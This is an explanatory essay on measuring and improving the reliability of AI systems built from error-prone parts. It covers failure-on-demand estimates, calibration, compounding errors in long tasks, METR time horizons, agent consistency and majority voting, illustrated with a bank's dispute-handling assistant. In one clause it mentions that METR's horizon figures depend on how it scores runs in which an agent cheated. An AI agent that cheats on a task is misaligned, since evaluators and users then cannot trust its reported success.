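# Establishing the reliability of AI systems built from components that err

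## What it means for a system to be reliable, and to be shown reliable

In engineering, reliability is a system's ability to do what its users require, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers first developed the theory for hardware, whose parts wear out and break at random, and later applied it to software, which fails because of design mistakes. Reliability is a harder problem for systems built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate answers to requests), because every part of them makes mistakes. The models give wrong answers, the tests pass bad work, and human reviewers overlook errors.

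Whether a hospital or a bank should build on an AI assistant that gets one task in a hundred wrong depends on more than that error rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that reliability requirements should depend on how much harm a failure would do. They report that some nuclear protection systems, which act only when a reactor strays towards danger, may fail on no more than one occasion in 10,000, while the usual target for airliner flight-control software is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Where failures do less harm, a much less reliable system can be good enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reads its output before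 it takes effect, but unacceptable when it works alone. The hospital and the bank therefore also need to know which tasks go wrong, what happens after an error, and how the error rate was estimated.

### The terms, on one example

A bank might use an AI assistant to handle disputes over card charges, a case adapted from *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026). When a customer writes in, a search program fetches the account summary and the bank's policies, a language model drafts the reply, a second program flags doubtful drafts, and a clerk reads the flagged drafts before they go out. Each of these, including the clerk, is a component, meaning any part whose output the system depends on. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that if a system meets its requirements only when people act in certain ways, those people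 are part of the system, and the evidence for its reliability should include an estimate of how likely they are to act that way.

An error is a mistake by a component. A system fails when its final output does not meet the requirement, whatever the cause. Either can happen without the other. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that in a chain of language models, a later component may mask an earlier error, pass it on, or turn it into a different one. Sound components can also make up a faulty system. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, its assumptions about the flight no longer held and the system failed catastrophically.

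To call an output a failure, one needs a specification, a statement of what counts as correct. For the bank, wrong advice about a charge is plainly a failure, and so is a message that reports a dispute as resolved when it is not. It is harder to decide how to classify a conversation that the assistant hands over to a human, or one that the customer abandons. If every handover counts as a success, an assistant that hands over every conversation has a perfect record.

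A demand is one complete task put to the system, here one dispute from opening to close, however many messages it takes. The operational profile is the mix of demands that the system meets in use, with their frequencies. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn from that mix. If $p(d)$ is the share of demands of kind $d$, and $q(d)$ the chance of failure on a demand of that kind, then

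$$\text{PFD} = \sum_d p(d)\,q(d).$$

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the profile. Two banks run the identical assistant:

| Kind of dispute | Chance of failure | Share at the high-street bank | Share at the online bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 0.25% | 80% | 40% |
| Cancelled subscription | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Suspected fraud | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| **All disputes (PFD)** | | **1.0%** | **4.5%** |

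The same software fails one time in a hundred at the high-street bank and more than four times as often at the online bank. Even at the high-street bank, the average hides the fact that half of all failures fall on the one customer in twenty who suspects fraud. Real scores also vary widely. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed the inferred reliability.

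For the same reason, the number of faults in a system is a poor guide to its reliability. Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao also describes, found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

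Probability applies even to an ordinary program that always fails on the same inputs. Newcomers sometimes object to this, but Littlewood and Strigini, who accept that such failures are repeatable, point out that nobody knows which inputs will come next or which untried inputs will trigger a fault. Probability describes that uncertainty. Language models' failures are less repeatable, because the same request can produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next.

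Reliability is also narrower than safety. A system that often fails is unreliable but still safe if it always shuts down harmlessly, while a system that seldom fails may be reliable but unsafe if its failures kill people. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction.

### Being reliable, showing it, and earning trust

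Discussions of AI regularly confuse three questions: whether the assistant is reliable, whether anyone can show that it is, and whether people's trust in it is proportionate. The reliability of the bank's assistant is a fact about the assistant and its customers, whether or not anyone knows it. Demonstrated reliability depends on the available evidence. Trust concerns what people believe and, more importantly, what they do. A clerk who sends a draft without reading it is relying on it, whatever he would say in a survey.

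A system can be reliable before anyone has enough evidence to show it. Zhao proposes, as an illustration, that the bank should accept its assistant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. Under this rule, the bank would wrongly accept a system with a failure rate of 2.5% or more roughly one time in twenty at most. Suppose the bank tries 100 disputes, drawn independently from its real traffic, and finds one serious failure. The estimated failure rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 4.7%, so the assistant does not pass. If the bank tries 1,000 disputes and finds ten serious failures, the estimate is still 1%, but the bound falls to about 1.7% and the assistant passes, though it may have been equally reliable in both tests. These figures are valid only if whoever judged the replies made no mistakes, which is a strong assumption.

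Most published figures for AI systems come from benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks on which developers compare models, and these were seldom meant to support such a claim. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately favours hard and suspicious cases, from testing to decide on acceptance, which imitates real use. Challenging benchmarks resemble fault-finding tests, so a score of 99% on one of them does not imply a PFD of 1% at any bank. An assessor can use benchmark results only after connecting the test tasks to the operational profile and stating the uncertainty.

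People can trust a system too much or too little. Spreadsheets are the classic case of too much trust. Littlewood and Strigini observe that people base decisions on them with few formal checks, although researchers have found errors in them to be extremely frequent. The harm from too little trust is less visible. Regulators who lack confidence in a new product may delay its licence at huge expense, even if the product is sound. The National Research Council adopted a definition of dependability that addresses both problems, the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" matters because a record of satisfied users is evidence that people trust the service, but only indirect evidence that it deserves their trust.

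### Knowing which answers to doubt

If the assistant attached to each reply a probability that it is correct, the clerk could read the doubtful replies and accept the others unread. Whether this works depends on the calibration and discrimination of the probabilities. They are well calibrated if they match how often the replies are correct, so about 80% of the replies marked 80% should be correct. They discriminate well if they are higher for correct replies than for wrong ones. One can measure discrimination by pairing each correct reply with each wrong one and counting how often the correct one has the higher probability.

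The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For example, two assistants assess the same five disputes, and each gets the first four right and the fifth wrong.

| Dispute | Outcome | Confidence, assistant A | Squared gap | Confidence, assistant B | Squared gap |
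|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.160** | | **0.146** |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated on these five replies, but its scores are useless to the clerk, who must read either all of the replies or none. Assistant B is badly calibrated, since its replies marked 0.6 are always right, but the clerk can catch the one mistake by reading only the replies scored below 0.5. The Brier scores hardly differ. With enough past cases, the bank could also correct B's scores by learning that 0.6 means "almost surely right". Past cases would not make A's scores useful, because those scores carry no information about which reply is wrong.

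The difference matters because calibration and discrimination have not improved together. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks (GAIA) and simulated customer service (τ-bench), and asked each model after every task how confident it was. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer service but not on the general tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models. This evidence comes from only two benchmarks, and the customer-service results rest on 26 tasks. Still, a bank told that a model is "well calibrated" does not yet know whether the clerk can safely skip anything.

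### What changes when the system is general

A reactor protection system performs one function, and its engineers can specify the right response to each condition they foresee. A general assistant accepts whatever a user types, so no one can list every request it might receive, and users can word each one in endless ways that a person would regard as the same. Zhao reports a finding by Sclar and colleagues that changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are steadier, though Rabanser and colleagues found that many are still sensitive to rephrased instructions and that the latest have improved only modestly.

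Many open-ended demands also lack an agreed right answer. Two customers may want different things from a letter of complaint, and two reviewers may grade the same letter differently. Tasks that are not matters of taste can also be graded wrongly. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. These errors accounted for part of the models' apparent unreliability. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, measured calibration improved more than the other measures, because an agent that had confidently done the right thing no longer counted as overconfident.

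The way people use a system also changes over time. The National Research Council gives the example of a moving map in a cockpit. Designers do not treat the map as critical to flight, but a pilot may come to depend on it, and its failures then become more serious even though the software is the same. Customers of the bank who find that the assistant explains charges well will soon ask it whether they can afford a loan. The supplier may also replace the underlying model, and the old test results then apply to a system that no longer exists.

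Zhao holds that the probability of failure on demand is still meaningful under such conditions and is only harder to model. That seems right for the bank, which can restrict the assistant to disputes, sample its own traffic and repeat the tests when either the model or the traffic changes. It is much less convincing for a general assistant taken as a whole. Even Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, whose method is designed for language models, assume that each task starts in a fresh session without memory of earlier ones, and they therefore exclude long chains of dependent actions. No test could confirm or refute a supplier's claim that an assistant is "99% reliable" if the claim doesn't name the users and the tasks.

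### Two early statements of the problem

The idea that an intelligent machine will make mistakes is about as old as the electronic computer. In his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Alan Turing argued that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was answering an objection from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine that never answers wrongly must sometimes give no answer. A mathematician, according to the objection, would search for new methods and eventually decide. Turing replied that mathematicians also make mistakes while trying new methods, and that machines should be allowed to make them too.

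People often read too much into the remark, since the theorems exclude only a machine that always answers and is always right. They leave room for one that declines the hard cases, as the bank's assistant does when it hands a dispute to a human, and they imply nothing about how often an intelligent machine must err. A year later, in *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing gave a stronger reason to expect intelligent machines to err. The young Gauss, asked to add a long series of evenly spaced numbers, saw the shortcut and wrote down the sum at once. Had one number been off by one, the same insight might have led him to miss it and answer wrongly. A duller child adding term by term would not have made that mistake. Turing nonetheless wanted programmers to guard against errors. In the 1947 lecture, he said they should have the machine check, as it ran, that its results were related as they should be,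 and stop when they were not.

John von Neumann asked what a designer can do about parts that err. His lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treat error as "an essential part of the process under consideration", as important to the design as the intended logic. His construction, which repeats signals and takes majorities, showed that under certain assumptions unreliable parts can make a reliable whole. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann also used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. This case is harder for a designer because the whiskey affects all the neurons together, so a spare neuron would be as impaired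 as the one it replaced.

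## How small error rates add up over long tasks

So far the bank's assistant has only drafted replies, and a clerk could correct each one before it went out. Suppose the bank now lets the assistant settle disputes alone. It has to find the charge, read the merchant's records, apply the right policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. That might take twenty steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the result wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the assistant settles only about 82% of disputes correctly.

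The calculation is plain multiplication. If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, then

$$P(\text{whole task succeeds}) = p^n.$$

To complete all $n$ steps with probability $s$, a system must therefore complete each step with probability $p = s^{1/n}$. When $s$ is high, the error rate allowed per step is roughly the failure rate allowed for the whole task divided by the number of steps. A system that must complete a 1,000-step task 99% of the time can make about one error per 100,000 steps.

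| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 69,314 steps |

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, which may not be true. Suppose an assistant misunderstands one customer in a hundred and gets every step of that customer's dispute wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole dispute, however long it is. When errors cluster in a few disputes like this, fewer disputes fail than the formula predicts. The chance that a task fails is never more than the sum of its steps' chances of failing, so an engineer who doubts independence can use that sum as a rough upper limit. A task of 100 steps, each of which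 fails once in 10,000 attempts, fails at most 1% of the time.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the formula is in an argument against language models. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it, including its own output. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that this method makes long answers almost certain to be wrong. If $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if $e$ is 1%, the chance of a correct answer falls to a half after about 70 tokens, or a few sentences.

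A page of Japanese reading notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces LeCun's statement of the argument. He accepts that training can make $e$ smaller, but maintains that nothing can remove the problem while models write in this way. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining requests are too varied to cover.

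Models now write thousands of tokens of working code in one go, so either $e$ is very small or the argument assumes something false. Miranda lists three assumptions: $e$ is the same for every token, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption.

The assumption of a uniform $e$ also looks wrong. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. They propose two error rates, a larger one for these "key" tokens and one close to zero for the rest. Suppose 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, each of them is right 99% of the time, and the others are always right. The whole answer is then right about 40% of the time, whereas LeCun's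 formula, with a 1% error rate for every token, gives 0.004%. This doesn't refute LeCun, because if key tokens stay at 9% of the text however long it gets, success still declines exponentially, though eleven times more slowly. For the decline to be slower than exponential, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize. They say that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

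The argument depends most on its third assumption. The essayist Gwern objected, in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong intermediate answer, notice it and correct it. The probability of error then rises and afterwards falls, which LeCun's formula does not allow. Miranda suggests replacing the formula with one in which the model is either on track or off track. If it goes off track with probability $e$ at each step and gets back on with probability $r$, the chance that it is on track after $n$ steps is

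$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 20%, this levels off at about 95% however long the task is. Miranda proposes testing the two formulas against each other on systems that include a strict checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but reports no results.

Whether an error can be repaired depends partly on what counts as success. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) bases its results for long outputs on the distance between the model's text and a reference text, and assumes that later tokens never reduce this distance. That assumption is fair if the whole text must match, but it makes less sense for a mathematical problem, where a wrong line does no harm if it is later corrected. The bank's assistant can likewise correct a wrong figure in its notes, but it may be unable to recover a refund that it has sent to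 the wrong account. LeCun's formula is roughly right for actions that nobody can undo and for mistakes that nothing in the system detects. A system that can catch errors as they happen can complete much longer tasks, and the next section describes an experiment that ran a million steps without a mistake by voting on each step.

### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

An error rate can also change during a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with an easy task that required no outside knowledge or planning, so only its length could make it hard. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

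All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have given the same result, but the model started well above that, so its accuracy was falling as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen over the turns for two reasons. Models do worse when their input is long, as it was by the later turns, and they might also have been imitating their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain wrong totals at a rate they chose, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length did matter. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches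 a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Larger models lost less accuracy as the input grew, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

The reasoning versions of Qwen3, however, which are trained to reason at length before answering, were just as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In ordinary models, deleting old turns from the record also reduced self-conditioning, but telling the models to check their own work did not fully remove it. For a long job, it may therefore be safer to give the model a clean summary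 of the current state of the work than a full history of its attempts.

The same experiments show that a short test can reveal little about performance on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn while remaining right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If their errors were independent, these lengths correspond to about one error per 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one per 2,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models would have scored above 99.9% on a test of single additions, so the difference between them would have been easy to miss.

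All of these models now have successors, and adding up numbers is not much like real work, but the researchers also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task), including GAIA. Their measure of success on the whole task also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, so it may understate what models can do where errors are easy to undo.

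### Half-lives and time horizons

Nobody can count the steps in most real work, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, runs each agent about six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

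Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results roughly fitted a very simple model. Suppose that for every minute of human time in a task, an agent has the same small chance of failing. Success then decays with length as a radioactive substance does with time, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

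An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the chain rule again, with minutes in place of steps. Setting $S(t)$ equal to the required success rate $s$ gives the horizon for that rate:

$$T_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50}.$$

The 80% horizon works out to 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon to 0.152 times, and the 99% horizon to 0.0145 times, or about one-seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. METR reported at the time that horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord estimated that, at that rate, agents would complete tasks of any given length with 99% success about four years after they did so with 50% success.

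The 80% horizons that METR has measured are shorter than this model predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon measured | Measured 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (METR's old task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

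The first gap is within the margin of error. The Opus gap is large, though estimates for single models are noisy. METR added the Mythos figures in the latest update to its page, in May 2026, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The values also depend on how METR scores runs in which an agent cheated, which a later section discusses.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the constant rate, as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted the curve $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$. The hazard (the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far) is constant if $k$ is 1 and declines over time if $k$ is below 1. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while for people $k$ was about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to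 fail once it has survived the early part of a task. Agents would then do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon than they would under a constant rate, and worse on shorter ones, which would explain the low 80% horizons.

The data don't establish this, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and its hazard is constant on every task. Its overall success falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours. The ratio of these times is 0.22, well below 0.322, even though the hazard doesn't fall during any task. The ratio is low because most of the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

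Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's fitted curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from tasks on which the hazard rises. The Opus and Mythos figures meet this condition, so they are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within each task. METR's repeated runs confirm that tasks of similar length differ a great deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

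Repeated runs can also help show whether the hazard changes during a task. Under Zhao's assumptions, if the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, requiring a second success lowers the chance of success less than doubling the length does, and if the hazard falls, it lowers it more. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model for which the hazard clearly fell. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results counted against a falling or constant hazard, while in the newer data the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes, among other things, that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. Experiments that vary the length of a single task, as Sinha and colleagues did,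 are better suited to answering the question.

Someone choosing an agent can safely infer little from its 50% horizon about the length of task on which it is nearly always right. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and found that one gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the other. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the others, which is plausible, but a bank that needs 99% success also needs to know how long the 99% horizon is. To find out, the bank would have to run the agent many times on its own disputes.

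### Whether agents have become more dependable

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew from about an hour to at least 16 hours. Rabanser and colleagues, whose findings on confidence are in the previous section, asked whether agents had also become more dependable in ways that a success rate does not measure. They ran agents built on the same 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 validation tasks and each of the 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail one time in five.

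Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** how much accuracy survives tool failures, changes of format and rewording.
- **Predictability:** calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.
- **Safety:** how often an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the breaches are.

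The overall score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Newer agents broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well. Consistency improved little. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but in different orders, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

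These results seem to conflict with METR's original paper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The two groups use the word "reliability" differently. In METR's sense, a more reliable agent fails less often. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from the success rate, and their formula for consistent outcomes shows the effect. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs at a task, its score on that task is

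$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

An agent that always succeeds scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in one run out of five scores 0.36, the same as one that succeeds in four out of five. An agent could therefore cut its failure rate on a task from 80% to 20% without changing its consistency score. The flat trend is good evidence that agents' results still vary from run to run, but the number of failures could have fallen sharply.

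Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks and tried just one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) on each. A language model judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures is partly subjective. They set temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero wherever they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones they tested. Reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran on their defaults, so comparisons with older models are inexact.

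A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate measure, because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that it holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as agents improve.

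The reply is persuasive for long tasks, where even an error rate of one in a thousand per step is far from perfect. How the failures are distributed also matters to the bank. Suppose two assistants each settle 90% of disputes correctly. One always fails on disputes over foreign currency, so the bank can send those to a clerk. The other fails on a different tenth of the same disputes each time it runs, so the bank cannot predict which ones need a clerk. But a second run on the same dispute may well produce a different answer, and the bank would then at least know that something was wrong.

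## Repeating the work and taking a vote

When two runs of the bank's assistant disagree, the bank cannot tell which one is wrong, but a third run can settle the question by majority. Suppose the assistant only has to decide whether to refund a charge, so there are two possible answers, and each run is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two runs are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

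$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

If each of three independent runs is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The proportional gain is larger when the individual runs are more accurate. At an error rate of 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, about 34 times less often than a single run.

Two-out-of-three voting depends heavily on the errors being independent, an assumption that the next section examines. It also works best when the three components are about equally good. If the bank has one excellent model that errs 1% of the time and adds two cheap ones that each err 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 4.3% of the time, and the bank would do better to use the excellent model alone. Tunctürk and colleagues met this problem when they modelled a vote among three language-model agents. On the harder tasks, where the strongest agent rarely failed, most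 system failures in their model came from the two weaker agents failing together. The model assumes that the strongest agent is outvoted whenever both weaker agents fail, which they acknowledge is a conservative approximation.

### When more voters make the answer worse

Voting does not always help. The reduction in the error rate from using three voters instead of one is

$$q - (3q^2 - 2q^3) = q(1-q)(1-2q),$$

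which is positive when $q$ is below one half and negative when $q$ is above it. If each run is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to larger groups. As *Cognitive Cells* (2026) puts it, if independent voters are each right with a probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows. If each voter is instead wrong more than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Both results hold because the share of right votes in a large group settles close to each voter's chance of being right, so it almost always falls on the same side of one half as that chance.

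| Each voter is wrong | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% | practically never |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 98% |

Whether a vote helps depends on the chance of error on the particular question, which can be high even when the average is low. An assistant that settles 90% of all disputes correctly may settle only 20% of foreign-currency disputes correctly, and taking a vote on those would make its results worse. A vote also could not have helped with the tasks that GPT-5 failed in every one of METR's runs.

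When there are only two possible answers, a model must be right more than half the time for voting to help. With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time, and otherwise abstains. The researchers call it 16 times and take the most common answer, counting ties as losses. If all the wrong calls give the same answer, the vote is right only 7.4% of the time. If they are spread evenly over 32 different answers, it is right 88.7% of the time. A vote on the amount of a refund could therefore succeed with a less accurate model than a vote on whether to give one, unless the model tends to repeat the same wrong amount.

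### Von Neumann's bundles of wires

A single vote at the end of a long computation does little, because by then every copy has probably gone wrong somewhere. The voter may also fail. Von Neumann's 1956 construction deals with both problems. His machines consist of "organs", each of which receives on-or-off signals on a few wires and sends one out. Each time an organ acts, it gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$. Without correction, such a machine gradually loses its information, and a memory organ that should hold a single bit ends up as likely to be wrong as right.

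He first tried building the network three times and feeding the three results into a majority organ. But the majority organ errs too, and a machine with a single output wire can't be more reliable than the last organ on that wire. Repeating the vote at every stage also roughly tripled the number of organs with each further stage. For a computation 160 stages deep, he calculated that the machine would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ organs, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

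His second method, multiplexing, never brings the signal down to one wire. It has three steps:

1. **Replace each wire with a bundle.** A bundle of $N$ wires carries what one wire carried before. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction.
2. **Replace each organ with $N$ copies.** Each copy takes one wire from every incoming bundle and drives one wire of the outgoing bundle. Errors can add up here. If 5% of the wires are wrong in each of two incoming bundles, about 10% may be wrong in the outgoing one.
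3. **Restore the majority.** The machine shuffles the wires of the outgoing bundle and feeds them in threes to a further layer of majority organs. If a share $\alpha$ of the wires was wrong, about $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$ are wrong afterwards, apart from new mistakes by the majority organs. This is the two-out-of-three formula again, so 10% becomes 2.8%, and the next stage starts with a cleaner signal.

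The shuffling is essential because wires that branch from the same organ share its mistakes, so a majority vote among them would be no more reliable than a single wire.

For the full calculation, von Neumann built everything from one kind of organ, now called a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. Restoration then takes two layers of gates but works on the same principle. He found that the method works only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.07%. Above this threshold, the restoring organs add so many errors that the risk of malfunction never falls below a certain level, however thick the bundles are. Below it, thicker bundles can make the risk arbitrarily small. With organs that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion.

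The method needs $N$ times as many wires and $3N$ times as many organs. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% thicker would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He considered this impractical with the components of his day, though perhaps not with components as small as neurons. A much larger machine would not need much thicker bundles, because the redundancy this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, according to *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026).

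Von Neumann knew that his assumptions were generous. He called it unrealistic to give every organ the same constant chance of error, whatever its inputs and history. He also warned that, without proper shuffling, a network with feedback may perpetuate its errors. Similarly, the language models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment made more errors when their record already contained some. McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

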